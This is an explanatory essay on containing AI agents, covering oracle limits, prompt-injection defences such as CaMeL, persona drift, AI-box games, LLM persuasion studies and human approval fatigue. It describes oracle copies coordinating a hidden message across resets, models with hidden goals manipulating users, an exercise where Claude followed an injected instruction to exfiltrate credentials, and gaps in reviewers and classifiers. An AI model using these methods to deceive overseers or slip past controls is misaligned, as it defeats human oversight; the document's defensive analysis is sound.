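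An oracle limited to *n* bits can choose among 2<sup>*n*</sup> answers, but the harm it can cause depends on what people do after each one. Let *f*(*a*) be the action people take after answer *a*, and let *H* measure the harm of an action. The most harm a hostile oracle can cause is then the largest value of *H*(*f*(*a*)) over all the answers it can give. Allowing fewer bits removes some answers, but even two are enough for a disaster if people respond to one of them with a disastrous action.

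The same formula explains why the oracle is useful. If people take the same action whatever the oracle answers, it can neither influence nor help them. They benefit only when an answer can change their decision, but a false answer from a hostile oracle can then lead them to a worse one.

Yampolskiy's "safe questions" limit the harm an AI's answer can do by restricting the decision it informs. A question is safe if a person could have answered it without the AI. In his example, a researcher has two candidate cures for cancer, each of which takes three years to test. Exactly one works, and the researcher has no idea which. Choosing by coin toss gives an average wait of four and a half years. An honest oracle cuts this to three years. A lying one raises it to six, but the researcher could have waited that long after an unlucky toss.

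This reasoning is sound for one question, but it weakens over a long series. A coin would choose the wrong cure in all of 100 such cases about once in 10<sup>30</sup> attempts, while a hostile oracle could do so every time. The oracle could also tell the truth about minor matters until people trusted it with larger ones. Critics doubt that important questions often come in this form, and they expect a superintelligence to persuade people to relax the rules gradually.

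Operators could try to prevent such long-term plans by erasing the oracle's memory. *Strategies for an unfriendly oracle AI with reset button* (Häggström, 2018) examines a proposal by the philosopher Toby Ord for an oracle that answers only yes or no and returns to its starting state after every answer. But each new copy after a reset reasons in the same way, so the copies might follow a common plan without communicating. For example, if the wording or date of a question revealed its place in the series, each copy could supply the next bit of a message they would all have chosen. Somebody outside would still have to collect the bits and recognize them as a message.

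### What restriction costs today's agents

Commercial agents do far more than answer yes or no, so developers can measure how much a restriction reduces an agent's usefulness by counting the tasks it still completes. The best-known measurements come from defences against prompt injection, an attack in which someone hides instructions in material the agent will read.

*Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (Debenedetti, Shumailov and colleagues, 2025) describes CaMeL, a Google DeepMind system that divides the work between two language models. One sees the user's request and writes a short program for the task, but doesn't see untrusted material such as emails and web pages. The other reads that material but has no tools. Separate software runs the program, tracks where each piece of data came from and checks every action against a security policy.

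Suppose a user asks the agent to send Bob the document he requested at the last meeting, and the agent has to find Bob's address in the meeting notes. A sentence hidden in those notes might lead an ordinary agent to delete files or write to a stranger. In CaMeL, the notes can supply an address but cannot add a step to the program. An attacker could still plant a false address, so the policy also checks whether the recipient is allowed to see the document.

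Debenedetti and colleagues tested CaMeL on AgentDojo, a set of 97 tasks involving simulated email, banking, travel and workplace chat. CaMeL completed 77% of the tasks with its security guarantee in force, compared with 84% for an undefended agent, so the restriction reduced the number of completed tasks by about one-twelfth. CaMeL also processed nearly three times as much text, which makes it slower and more expensive.

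CaMeL's performance varies widely between tasks, which the average doesn't show. It handles a request well if the model can write the program without seeing the data. It has much more trouble with a request such as "do everything on the list my colleague emailed me", because the user wants an untrusted email to determine the agent's actions, and CaMeL is designed to prevent that.

The loss was greater for agents that operate a computer through its screen. In *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too*, Foerster and colleagues (2026) had a trusted model write a complete plan, with branches for different situations, before the agent looked at anything an attacker might control. On OSWorld, a benchmark of ordinary desktop tasks, this design kept at most 57% of the performance of leading models. Clicks are harder to plan in advance than calls to an email program because the right click depends on what appears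 on the screen. An attacker could also alter the screen to push the agent into the wrong branch of a legitimate plan.

These figures will change as models get better at planning, and they measure only part of the usefulness that containment would take away. Both designs trust the model that writes the plan and protect it from hostile data. If that model had harmful aims, only the policy on actions would restrain it, and a stricter policy would probably block more of the useful tasks.

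Some popular agents are built to be more flexible, at far greater risk. *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (Pirch, Horlboge and colleagues, 2026) examines OpenClaw, an open-source assistant that works across a user's files, email, calendar and other accounts, and three similar systems. OpenClaw needs passwords, private files and permission to run commands. Users can also install "skills", which are written instructions for new kinds of task, sometimes with programs attached. The model chooses its actions as it works, so the same skill can lead to different actions at different times. This lets the assistant handle situations nobody planned for, but it also means nobody can review the exact actions beforehand.

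OpenClaw appeared in November 2025. By May 2026 it had over 100 publicly listed vulnerabilities, five of them critical, and VirusTotal, a service that scans files for malicious software, had documented hundreds of malicious skills. Rival projects offer stronger isolation, usually with fewer features. Others run an existing agent inside a secure wrapper, because an agent's usefulness is closely tied to the range of features it supports, as Pirch and colleagues found.

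Poor engineering causes some of this risk. In all four systems, the software controlling file access ran with the same privileges as the software handling incoming text, so an attacker who took over one could interfere with the other. Operating systems have long kept such functions apart, and users would lose little if agents did the same. All four systems also mixed trusted instructions with untrusted data in the text they gave the model. CaMeL's results suggest that separating these makes an agent less useful. Pirch and colleagues conclude that established techniques could mitigate many of the vulnerabilities, but that some of the agents' capabilities are insecure by design.

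### Competition between developers

Even a barrier that works does nothing if developers decline to use it. Babcock and colleagues sort containment methods by the burden they impose:

- Light containment includes firewalls, virtual machines and ordinary sandboxes. It is cheap and convenient enough for researchers who don't expect to build anything dangerous.
- Medium containment adds modest costs. Examples are specialized hardware, constant outside supervision with regular drills, and measures that stop the AI from learning about its researchers between runs.
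- Heavy containment is meant to hold a superintelligence. It might limit the AI to a few yes-or-no answers, or run it entirely on encrypted data, which is extremely slow.

Babcock and colleagues expect responsible researchers to accept containment measures that keep costs within the same order of magnitude. A 10% delay adds about five weeks to a year-long project, but a tenfold slowdown makes it take ten years. A developer that chose heavy containment would fall behind in a race, much as Vinge expected machines with strict built-in rules to do. Babcock and colleagues also warn that researchers may tolerate a container only up to a point, after which somebody disables an essential protection to get around an inconvenience.

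The argument is persuasive about a developer acting alone, but it assumes that rivals can avoid the same burden. A law or enforceable agreement requiring equal containment from everyone would remove much of the disadvantage. A barrier can also be a selling point. Anthropic reported in *Beyond permission prompts* that its sandbox reduced permission requests by 84% in internal use, because the agent could work inside fixed limits without asking about each step. But that sandbox is light containment, so the example doesn't show that developers would accept heavy containment.

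Competition also affects how long containment is worth maintaining. Yampolskiy held that people should never release a confined superintelligence, even if they had reason to think it was benign. Chalmers was not sure he agreed, because somebody will probably build an unconfined system anyway, and it would be better if the first one were benign.

### Tasks that need little access

Many valuable tasks require little access to the outside world. A system that translates documents or looks for tumours in medical scans does not need to send email or run commands. An agent that searches for mathematical proofs can work without a network connection, and a separate program can check its proofs. If that program is sound and people have stated the theorem correctly, it will reject any false proof, so people can benefit from a correct proof without trusting the agent that found it.

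Checking helps less with ordinary software. Tests can show that the coding agent's patch fixes the bug, but they rarely show that it does nothing else. Advice about a medical treatment or a company's strategy may be even harder to check, since the results can take years to appear and people never see what would have happened had they chosen differently.

The combination of permissions matters as well as their number. The programmer Simon Willison uses the phrase "lethal trifecta" for an agent that can read private data, receives content from strangers and can send information out. An agent with all three abilities is open to thefts like the one in Claude Cowork, and an operator can prevent them by removing any one. This is practical for an agent that summarizes private files, which needs no outside connection, or one that researches public websites, which needs no private files, but an email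 assistant normally needs all three abilities.

General-purpose agents make it hard to keep each opening in the barrier small. If one assistant handles fifty kinds of task, it holds every permission that any of them requires, even while updating a spreadsheet. An operator could grant permissions for each task and withdraw them afterwards, but somebody would then have to decide what every new task needs, and people who face many such requests soon stop reading them carefully.

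## Does making an agent believable make it harder to control?

Some agents must seem to have minds of their own to be useful. A game character that stands still until ordered to act is dull, but its makers still need it to do what the game requires. Designers of interactive drama began working on this problem around 1990. An interactive drama is a story in a simulated world where the audience plays one part and software plays the others.

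### The Oz project

Joseph Bates led one of the main research groups, the Oz project at Carnegie Mellon University. Mateas (1999), in *An Oz-Centric Review of Interactive Drama and Believable Agents*, explains that the group took the word "believable" from the character arts, such as animation and playwriting. A believable agent is a character that seems lifelike and whose actions make sense, so the audience can suspend disbelief. It need not be truthful or realistic, so Bugs Bunny counts as believable.

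The group drew up a list of requirements from what animators and playwrights had written about their craft. A believable character has a distinctive personality, shows emotion, changes over time and treats others according to its relationship with them. It also has its own drives and pursues them even when no one is interacting with it, because an innkeeper who freezes whenever the player looks away breaks the illusion.

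The innkeeper's behaviour therefore has to come from its own state, meaning its goals, its feelings and what it has just perceived. A story also needs certain events to happen in a certain order. The innkeeper's state doesn't include that order, so somebody outside the character has to supply it.

The Oz group wanted authors to keep fine control over both the characters and the story. Bates and Bryan Loyall created Hap, a programming language in which an author gives a character its own goals, several ways to pursue each goal, and the conditions that suit each way. Researchers in artificial life preferred to let personality emerge from simple mechanisms. Mateas objects that an author can then only make informed guesses about what will emerge until the system runs.

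A separate program, the drama manager, guided the story. A typical film has 12 to 15 important moments. Twelve events can occur in about 479 million different orders and 15 in about 1.3 trillion, and most of those orders make no sense as a story. The story's author wrote a scoring function that gave good orders high scores. Each time the player completed an important moment, the drama manager searched ahead to the end of the story, as a chess program searches through moves, trying the changes it could make and the player's possible responses. It then made the change most likely to lead to a high score, such as locking a door, bringing in a new character or giving an existing character something to do.

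### Why independent characters resist direction

It is difficult for a drama manager to direct characters that make their own decisions. *Towards Integrating Plot and Character for Interactive Drama* (Mateas and Stern, 2000) examines designs in which the manager occasionally gives such characters a goal. These designs can work if the manager intervenes only between scenes. Within a scene, though, a story advances in beats, each roughly one action and one reaction, so the manager would have to intervene constantly. Every new goal joins those the character is already pursuing, and the mixture produces surprising and usually unwanted behaviour.

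The author could build in goals that override all the others, or let the manager edit the character's goals directly. Mateas and Stern doubted that calling such a character autonomous was still useful. Scenes with several characters add to the difficulty. If two characters must reveal a secret by quarrelling, the author has to adjust their separate goals until the secret happens to come out.

Mateas and Stern's solution was to move most of the motives out of the characters. In the drama they were planning, a married couple named Grace and Trip invite the player to dinner, and their marriage falls apart. The drama manager picks a beat that suits the story so far and gives both characters a joint plan for it. Grace might hint at trouble in the marriage while Trip tries to change the subject by offering the player a drink. If the player accepts the drink, Trip feels closer to the player, Grace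 gets angry and the trouble stays hidden. If the player responds to Grace, more of the trouble is revealed. The manager records what happened and chooses the next beat.

Grace and Trip keep only low-level abilities, such as ways of walking or showing emotion. Without the drama manager, they would do almost nothing. In the finished work, *Façade* (2005), Grace seems to the player to be an unhappy woman with her own reasons for what she does, but most of those reasons are stored in the beats.

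Grace shows that a character can seem autonomous without being hard to control. Mateas and Stern gave the director more power to make the drama better. But their method takes a lot of work, because people have to write the beats in advance. They planned a play of 10 to 15 minutes, with three characters in a single location.

### An order that contradicts the character

Other researchers wanted characters to keep more independence and still accept orders. In *Directable Synthetic Characters* (2002), Assanie compared such a character to an improvising actor with an earpiece, who has to carry out the director's instructions without the audience noticing them.

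Suppose Marta, a castle porter who hates thieves, has caught the player with a stolen loaf and is marching them to the gate to throw them out. The next scene takes place in the great hall, so the director orders her to keep the player inside.

Marta could let go and walk away. The story would continue, but her behavior would no longer make sense. Assanie's classification of conflicts distinguishes three problems here. The order is incompatible with her current goal, since the player cannot be both inside and outside. Releasing a thief is out of character. She would also be switching abruptly from one goal to another for no reason the player can see.

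Assanie proposed that the character list several goals that would be reasonable at that moment and look for one that leads smoothly to the order. The program would give priority to goals that are close together in the character's goal hierarchy, that involve similar actions, or that the character might have chosen anyway. If Marta also has the goal of reporting thieves to the steward, who is in the hall, she can drag the player there just as angrily. If she has no suitable goal, the program can add one that leads to the order. Assanie reported no results but planned to test the idea by having players press a button whenever they thought somebody was directing a character.

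Mateas and Stern's design would avoid the contradiction. Marta would have no lasting wish to throw the player out, and the beat would give her and the steward a joint plan that ended in the hall.

Thespian, a system that Mei Si, Stacy Marsella and David Pynadath developed at the University of Southern California, gives the character priority. Each character gives different weights to several goals and chooses the action that serves them best overall. The director can influence a character only through these weights, which must fit what the character has already done. Many different weights usually fit, so the director has some choice.

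Suppose Marta gives weight *a* to getting rid of thieves and weight *b* to pleasing the steward. Throwing the player out fully achieves the first goal and does nothing for the second, so it is worth *a*. Taking the player to the hall half achieves the first goal and fully achieves the second, so it is worth *a*/2 + *b*. She goes to the hall if *b* is more than half of *a*. Catching a thief is consistent with *b* being above or below that threshold, so the director can choose weights that make her care enough about the steward's opinion to go to the hall. If she had insulted the steward five minutes earlier, those weights might no longer fit her behavior.

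Some orders are then impossible to carry out. Perhaps no motive that fits Marta's past would lead her to hand the thief the keys to the treasury. The director must drop the event or arrange it differently, for example by having the steward lose the keys where the player will find them. Here believability does limit control over the character, because the designers have ruled that she may never act without a motive.

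Löckelt, Pecourt and Pfleger (2005), in *Balancing Narrative Control and Autonomy for Virtual Characters in a Game Scenario*, call the general problem a trade-off between narrative control and character autonomy. Game designers describe a similar trade-off from the player's side. According to Newcomb (2016), in *Three Solutions to Three Problems in Interactive Fiction*, believable characters are complex, but "only simple characters can be manipulated for gameplay purposes". Players complain when they cannot see how to influence a character. Newcomb suggests putting characters under more stress as the story goes on, because stress makes people simpler. This difficulty is about how well players can predict a character, which is separate from how well a director can control it, since a character can follow the director's plan exactly and still baffle every player.

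### Characters played by language models

The developers of a character like Grace decide beforehand what she can say. With a language model, the developers describe the character in a prompt and the model generates the dialogue. In May 2025 Epic Games added a Darth Vader built this way to its online game *Fortnite*, with an AI version of the actor James Earl Jones's voice. Players soon got Vader to swear and use slurs (LeBlanc, 2025, *SAG-AFTRA Files Unfair Labor Practice Complaint Against Epic Games*). *Fortnite issues fix after players make AI-powered Darth Vader use homophobic slurs* (PinkNews, 2025) reports that clips also showed him making offensive remarks about LGBTQ+ people. *Fortnite*'s public account replied that the company had made quick fixes to keep Vader from repeating particular responses.

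Epic lost some control of Vader to the players, whose words went into the same model as Epic's description of the character. Vader had not developed aims of his own. The assistants that Pirch and colleagues studied had the same weakness, since they mixed trusted instructions with untrusted text. Fixing one bad response does little to prevent the next, because players can say anything they like.

Epic Games' later tool for building such characters limits what they can do more firmly than what they can say. *Bring NPCs to Life with AI-Powered Conversations* (2026) gives the example of a player who must reach a certain level and then convince a character that they deserve to enter a tournament. If the player succeeds, the system opens the city gates. The developer defines in advance which of the character's outputs can affect the game. If ordinary code checks the player's level, the gates may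 stay shut to a low-level player even if that player persuades the character.

The tool was still experimental in April 2026, and developers could not yet publish games that used it. Epic has added safety software on top of the model. It also forbids developers from creating characters that give medical or mental health guidance, or that play a date, romantic partner or other intimate companion.

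A ban on AI companions addresses a risk that would remain even if developers could control their characters better. A companion that follows its developer's description perfectly may still harm a lonely user if the description calls for total devotion. The developer fully controls this character, and the danger comes from how its convincing performance affects a user who believes it.

### Drift out of the trained persona

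An ordinary chatbot also plays a character. The model is first trained on a huge body of text, which enables it to continue the words of almost any speaker, and later training makes a helpful assistant the default. According to *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations* (2026), the writer Nostalgebraist argued in 2025 that this assistant is an underspecified fictional character and that patterns from the training data fill the gaps.

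Models can gradually move away from the personality that a developer trained or a user assigned, which is called persona drift. In 2024, Li and colleagues found significant drift within eight rounds of conversation. According to *Prompting Against Persona Drift* (2026), they suggested that the opening instructions have less influence as the conversation grows.

In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) studied how three open models represent the assistant character. They had each model answer 240 questions in 275 roles, from consultant to ghost, and recorded its activations, the numbers a neural network computes as it produces text. The roles differed mainly in how closely they resembled the ordinary assistant. Lu and colleagues then subtracted the average activation across the roles from the model's average activation when it answered as itself. This gives a direction,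 which they call the Assistant Axis, and a reply's position along it measures how assistant-like the model is at that point.

Lu and colleagues then simulated conversations of up to 15 turns, with another AI as the user. The models stayed near the assistant end in conversations about coding or writing, but moved well away from it in therapy-like conversations and philosophical discussions about AI. The user's latest message explained 53% to 77% of the variation in where the next reply fell on the axis, but only about 10% of the variation in how far the model moved from one reply to the next. Much of the drift was therefore a response to what the user had just written, and practical questions tended to bring the model back toward the assistant end.

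The further a model was from the assistant persona, the more often it answered a harmful question on the next turn (correlations of 0.39 to 0.52), though it did not always do so. The role also mattered, since "angel" and "demon" were about equally far from the assistant persona, but models playing the demon gave more harmful answers.

To hold a model to its persona, Lu and colleagues set a floor on its position along the axis, a method they call activation capping. At each chosen layer of the network, they replaced the activation *h* with

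*h* − *v* · min(⟨*h*, *v*⟩ − *τ*, 0),

where *v* is the axis, ⟨*h*, *v*⟩ is the position along it and *τ* is the floor. Suppose *v* has length one and the floor is 5. A reply at position 3 gives min(−2, 0) = −2, so the formula adds 2*v* and moves the reply up to 5. At position 7 the minimum is 0 and nothing changes. The best setting put the floor close to the assistant's usual position and applied it to 8 of the 64 layers in Qwen 3 32B and 16 of the 80 in Llama 3.3 70B.

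Capping reduced harmful answers by nearly 60% on prompts that tell the model to play someone willing to help with harm. The capped models did about as well as before on tests of instruction-following, general knowledge, mathematics and emotional intelligence. But these prompts had worked between 65% and 89% of the time, depending on the model, so a 60% reduction would still leave about a quarter to a third of them working.

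Lu and colleagues also replayed individual conversations with and without capping, using the same user messages. In one, a simulated user confided in Qwen and withdrew from other people. The uncapped model wrote, "I will be with you forever", and missed a possible allusion to suicide. The capped model was still supportive but encouraged the user to contact others. In another, Qwen had instructions to play a broker of inside information. With capping, it still played the role but refused the harmful requests or suggested legal alternatives.

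Those replays suggest that a model can keep some of a role while its developer limits the harm. But nobody scored the quality of the acting, and the limits probably made it somewhat worse, because pushing models away from the assistant end made them more willing to take on a role completely. The experiments also used simulated users and no frontier models.

### Does a more personal agent obey less?

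Coding agents offer a direct test, because their work sessions are long and researchers can check whether they follow instructions. In *ContextEcho*, Ding, Yu and colleagues (2026) collected 57 real sessions with Claude Code and Codex. At several points in a session, they copied its state, asked the copy an unrelated question and discarded the copy, so the question could not affect the work. For comparison, they asked the same question after meaningless text of the same length.

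After the meaningless text, a model asked about its favourite programming language said it had no preferences, but after a real session it chose Python. Ding and colleagues scored such answers from 0 to 3 for how closely they matched the usual assistant style. In one representative session, 17 of 23 models lost at least 0.30 points. The change often appeared early and did not grow steadily. Lu and colleagues found that coding kept models near the assistant end, which is compatible with this result because Ding and colleagues measured the wording of answers in much longer sessions.

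A model with a favourite language seems more like a person, but the effect on obedience was mixed. When the models continued the same coding task, the real history made their tool calls more accurate, probably because it contained useful information. In plain chat, the same history made the models ramble and ignore formatting instructions. One short reminder of the assistant's role, with an example, restored the usual style in nearly all the models tested. Unrelated insertions had a similar effect, so the interruption may have mattered more than the reminder.

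The clearest measured conflict between believability and restriction involves villains. Yi, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Too Good to be Bad*, had leading models play 800 fictional characters, divided equally among four moral levels. Another model graded each performance, taking off points for every lapse from the character's known traits. The average scores were:

| Type of character | Average score |
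|---|---|
| Moral paragons | 3.21 |
| Flawed but good | 3.14 |
| Egoists | 2.71 |
| Villains | 2.62 |

The models had particular trouble with deceitful and manipulative characters, and often played them as merely aggressive. Yi and colleagues attribute this to safety training. Another possible cause is that models have seen fewer villains, who made up 2.6% of the characters in the full collection. But egoists made up 27.5% and scored almost as badly, so scarcity is probably not the whole explanation. The effect of safety training is also hard to isolate because the comparison is between finished models. *The Rise of Darkness* (2025) also describes a trade-off between safety and good role-play, especially for villains.

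This conflict is real when the performance is itself what a developer wants to prevent. To play a convincing swindler, a model has to write convincing lies. These are harmless if the victim is another character, but the same words could cost a player their savings if the player takes them seriously. A developer who blocks all such text makes the swindler less convincing, and one who permits it relies on everyone knowing that it is fiction.

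Restrictions on actions do much less harm to a character's believability. An agent playing a villain can threaten to burn down a village without being able to delete a file or send an email.

How developers train a model for role-play also affects its safety. *Picky LLMs and Unreliable RMs* (2025) found that adding role-play to the training data usually weakened a model's safety, but sometimes improved it in Mistral and Qwen2. When the data also reinforced the model's own identity, adding role-play had little effect on safety. *Beyond Refusal Patterns* (2026) describes training a model to take on a safe role permanently, as a defence against prompts that try to give it a dangerous one.

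Bates's group could open an Oz character's program and read its goals because a person had written them. A language model's dispositions come from training, and developers learn much about them by running the model. This is the loss of authorial control that Mateas feared from emergence, and it has little to do with how lifelike the model seems. A coding agent with no personality has the same problem, and it may be harder to direct than Grace, whose writers could change her motives by rewriting a beat.

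## Can people be relied on as part of the barrier?

Many containment plans leave the final decision to a person. An agent might persuade or deceive that person. Someone who has approved two hundred harmless requests may also approve the next one without reading it. The figures now available suggest that inattention is a more common problem than persuasion, which writers on AI safety have worried about for decades.

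### The AI-box experiments

In 2002 Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on the dangers of advanced AI, argued with people who wanted to seal an AI inside a computer and let it communicate with its programmers only by text. They said nothing it typed could make them release it. Yudkowsky replied that an AI smarter than humans could "take over a human mind through a text-only terminal", and offered to make the point by playing the AI himself.

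In the game, one person plays the AI and another the gatekeeper, and they talk by text for at least two hours. The AI player wins only if the gatekeeper knowingly decides to let the AI out. Tricking the gatekeeper into typing the words that release the AI doesn't count, and neither does winning a smaller concession that a real AI could exploit, such as limited internet access. The AI player may lie, but may not offer real bribes or make real threats. The gatekeeper may refuse for a bad reason or for no reason.

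Other rules favour the AI player. The gatekeeper has to keep talking until time runs out, can't consult friends and has sole authority over the release. The AI player decides the result of any test the gatekeeper runs. If the gatekeeper demands a cure for cancer, the AI player can announce one, and within the game it works. Yudkowsky wrote these rules after his first two games, whose players had agreed only on secrecy and a minimum time.

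Yudkowsky's first opponents, Nathan Russell in March 2002 and David McFadzean that July, both let him out. He would have owed them $10 and $20 respectively if they had kept him in. According to *AI-Box Experiment*, a later account, he won the third game and lost the last two, and the stakes rose as high as $5,000. Justin Corwin played the AI in 26 further games. He set no time limit and approached his opponents, whereas Yudkowsky's had come to him. According to LessWrong Wiki's *AI boxing*, which gives no exact score for Corwin, the two men got out on "many - but not all" occasions.

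### What the games can show

Yudkowsky played the AI only against people who favoured boxing AI and said they couldn't imagine an AI persuading them to release it. He secured his release three times with only human intelligence, and even one release would refute the claim that nobody could persuade a committed gatekeeper. He also lost twice, which shows that a determined gatekeeper can hold out.

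The games support few other conclusions. Yudkowsky has never published the conversations, so nobody can check whether his arguments would work on a prepared guard or depended on some feature of the game. He defended the secrecy by arguing that readers who saw the winning argument would say it wouldn't have worked on them. He called the results "strictly anecdotal evidence". Three releases in five games would be compatible with a true success rate anywhere from about 15% to 95%, even if his opponents had been a random sample.

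It isn't clear whether a real guard would be easier or harder to persuade than someone playing one in a game. In a forum discussion, *ai box role plays*, one side argued that a real guard should be harder to convince because the consequences matter. The other answered that a player trying to win can ignore any consequence within the story, while a real guard might open the box if that seemed best. Later games didn't settle the question. The gatekeeper who wrote *I played the AI box game as the Gatekeeper — and lost* lived with the AI player and had no money at stake. In another game, the forum user lessdazed failed to get out, and the players then halved their bet because the ending had depended on details they hadn't specified.

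The rules also remove most of the protections an organization would give a guard. A real guard could end the conversation, ask a colleague or have somebody else run the tests. Yudkowsky suggested variants with a committee of gatekeepers but left them for others to try. Babcock and colleagues took the games as a reason to restrict contact with the AI. They argued that an untrusted AI past some level of intelligence should not hold two-way conversations at all, and that past a still higher level, staff should be careful even with its log files.

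### How persuasive are current models?

Language models let researchers replace the human player with an AI and keep the transcripts. *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (Hölbling, Maier and Feuerriegel, 2025) combined seven studies with 17,422 participants and found practically no average difference between AI and human persuaders (a standardized difference of 0.02, where 0.2 usually counts as small). But results varied between the studies, and several used models as old as GPT-3. In one of the newer studies, a quiz experiment, Claude 3.5 Sonnet was better than people at leading participants to right or wrong answers (Jack Clark, *Import AI 414*).

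Newer models are more persuasive, and size is not the main reason. *Successive Training Stages and Large Language Model Persuasion* (2026) describes a study of 76,977 people, 19 models and 707 political issues, in which later training and prompting affected persuasiveness far more than model size did.

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports the most demanding comparison of AI and human persuaders so far, with four experiments, 6,923 participants and 18,978 conversations. Participants rated their agreement with a policy from 0 to 100, chatted by text with an AI or a human persuader, and then rated it again. A control group chatted with an AI about something non-political. The human persuaders included debaters who had reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition. These debaters helped choose the issues,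 were paid to research them and competed for prizes of up to £1,000.

| Human persuaders | Number | Shift in opinion, compared with control (points) | AI's lead (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary online workers | 132 | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Best performers in a persuasion tournament | 87 | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 19 | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters | 56 | 8.3 | 4.6 |

Among people who initially opposed the policy, 48% of those who talked to an AI ended up supporting it, compared with 24% to 34% for the human groups. The AI also raised more money for charity. Participants could donate any part of a £1 bonus, and the AI increased donations by 21 pence on average, compared with about 7 pence for canvassers from a firm that had raised money for the same charity.

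The AI's advantage in persuasion seems to come from volume. It wrote 294-word messages almost instantly, while debaters took about a minute and a half to write 54 words. When Hackenburg and colleagues held the AI to human length and speed, it did no better than debaters who had practised against it (difference 0.0 points, 95% CI −1.7 to 1.6). Slowing it down cut the number of checkable factual claims from about 37 per conversation to about 12. The number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate claims did. Participants were very poor at noticing when a persuader had made things up.

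### From political opinions to a gatekeeper's decision

These participants had no standing order to refuse, no training and nothing to lose by changing their minds about a policy, so an average shift of 13 points doesn't tell us how often a guard would break a rule. The AI's effect also mostly faded, from 12.9 points to 1.9 five to ten months later. That fading is less reassuring for containment, because a gatekeeper who is persuaded only briefly can still open the barrier.

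A guard may be more vulnerable than a voter in another way. Voters usually have their own views on immigration or taxes, but someone deciding whether an agent needs a password may know only what the agent has told them about the task. In the experiments, false claims were as persuasive as true ones.

Wachowiak, Blain and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Wardens*, came closer to the gatekeeper's situation. In their study, 120 people each made four decisions with an AI adviser, which had a hidden goal in half the cases. In one scenario, a coding agent meant to help build a website tried to get access to the user's entire home folder. Across the four scenarios, people's decisions matched the hidden goal 65.4% of the time. This figure overstates the effect of the manipulation because it includes any choices they would have made anyway.

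Some participants also had a "warden", a second, weaker model that read the conversation and privately warned them of manipulation but could not block anything. With its advice, the hidden goal succeeded 30.4% of the time, and in the file-access scenario the success rate fell by 39 percentage points. The warnings also reduced the success of honest advisers by 8.6 points. However, people warned about an honest coding agent usually didn't refuse outright but offered something narrower, such as uploading only the files it needed.

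None of these experiments tested trained guards with real authority, but they make it reasonable to assume that a current model can argue at least as well as a skilled person, and to design the gatekeeper's job accordingly.

### Routine approval

An agent rarely needs to argue for permission. Coding agents ask to take ordinary steps all day, and people usually say yes. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (August 2026) reports a 97% approval rate in Claude Code, compared with an earlier figure of 93%.

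Most permission requests are harmless, and even a perfect reviewer would approve those, so a high approval rate doesn't prove carelessness. To test reviewers directly, Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers for a coding study and replaced one permission request in each session with a plainly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. They refused about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session, but only about 5% after 50 or more earlier requests. A classifier blocked 89% of the same commands, regardless of session length.

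Anthropic published these figures to justify replacing manual approval with that classifier. The testers were also not working on their own projects, so some may have felt that nothing was at stake. Anthropic's data from real use also favor the classifier. Among sessions that its safety system had flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained serious harm that the user had not explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4% of those with the classifier. But users had chosen their own settings, so the two groups may have differed in other ways.

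People also loosen approval settings as they gain experience. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) found that users with fewer than 50 sessions let Claude Code run without manual approval in roughly 20% of sessions. By 750 sessions, the share was over 40%. By June 2026, almost half of active command-line users had written standing rules that let some commands run without approval, and many of these rules were broad enough to allow nearly anything.

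Experienced users still supervise the agent. They interrupted it in about 9% of its turns, compared with 5% for newer users. Anthropic interprets this as a change of method, from checking each step to watching and stepping in. An interruption can stop a bad plan halfway, but it doesn't help once the agent has taken an irreversible action. In a sample of nearly a million agent actions from its customers' own software, Anthropic's models classified only 0.8% as irreversible, though that is still about 8,000 actions.

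An attacker can sometimes get past the barrier by deceiving the person who uses the agent. In an internal exercise in February 2026, a researcher at Anthropic emailed an employee a prompt that looked like an ordinary request from a colleague but contained an instruction to send secret credentials to an outside address. The employee ran it. When the researchers repeated the prompt 25 times, Claude complied 24 times. The instruction looked authorized because it came from the employee, and Anthropic concluded that only limits on file and network access could have stopped Claude from sending the credentials.

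### One dangerous request in a thousand

Suppose a reviewer receives 400 requests each working day, and one in 1,000 is dangerous. That makes two dangerous requests a week, or 100 in a year of 250 working days. Spending a minute on each request would take six hours and 40 minutes a day. Spending five seconds on each would take about half an hour, but the reviewer could hardly do more than glance at them.

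A reviewer as attentive as Anthropic's testers would approve about 86 of the 100 dangerous requests. One who caught 90% would still approve about ten, and would have about one chance in 38,000 of stopping all 100 over the year. For even odds of stopping them all, a reviewer could miss no more than about one dangerous request in 145.

Reviewers don't learn to be careful from experience, either, because one who approves everything is right 99.9% of the time and may go days without seeing a dangerous request.

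The reviewer's workload falls if software screens the requests first. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* (March 2026) reports that, in tests, the classifier wrongly blocked 0.4% of ordinary actions and missed 17% of a small set of 52 real actions in which an agent had exceeded its instructions. At those rates, if every blocked action went to the reviewer, they would see about two requests a day instead of 400 and could spend ten minutes on each. But about 17 dangerous requests a year would get through without anyone seeing them.

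### Using people where they are reliable

People do scrutinize some decisions. Claude Code users rejected 39% of the plans the agent presented for approval, compared with 3% of individual permission requests. They probably rejected many of those plans over quality rather than danger, but the rejections show that people read a plan before agreeing to it. A plan is also easier to judge than a single command because it shows what the command is for.

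People have also stopped agents by refusing them. Some of the 52 actions in Anthropic's test set went no further because an employee said no, and the maintainer of a software project kept out an agent's code by rejecting it. Anthropic grants that switching to the classifier is "arguably a regression" for someone who carefully checks every action. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier detected the danger but wrongly treated it as something the user had agreed to, and an attentive user would know they hadn't.

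Fixed rules help because a gatekeeper who follows one doesn't have to win an argument with the agent. Claude Code's classifier, for example, is designed never to approve "hard denies", a category that includes sending code or secrets to outside parties. A user who wants such an action has to leave the mode that uses the classifier or run the command personally. However, a rule is only as firm as the procedure for changing it, because an agent could try to persuade whoever has the power to change it.

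Operators can also limit what the agent may say to the gatekeeper. Anthropic's classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's proposed actions, but not the agent's explanations, because they might persuade it to make a bad decision. It caught fewer of the 52 test cases when it was also given the explanations and the results of earlier actions. A human gatekeeper could likewise read only the request and get any background from someone other than the agent. When an explanation is necessary, limiting its length and speed would remove the advantage that Hackenburg and colleagues measured.

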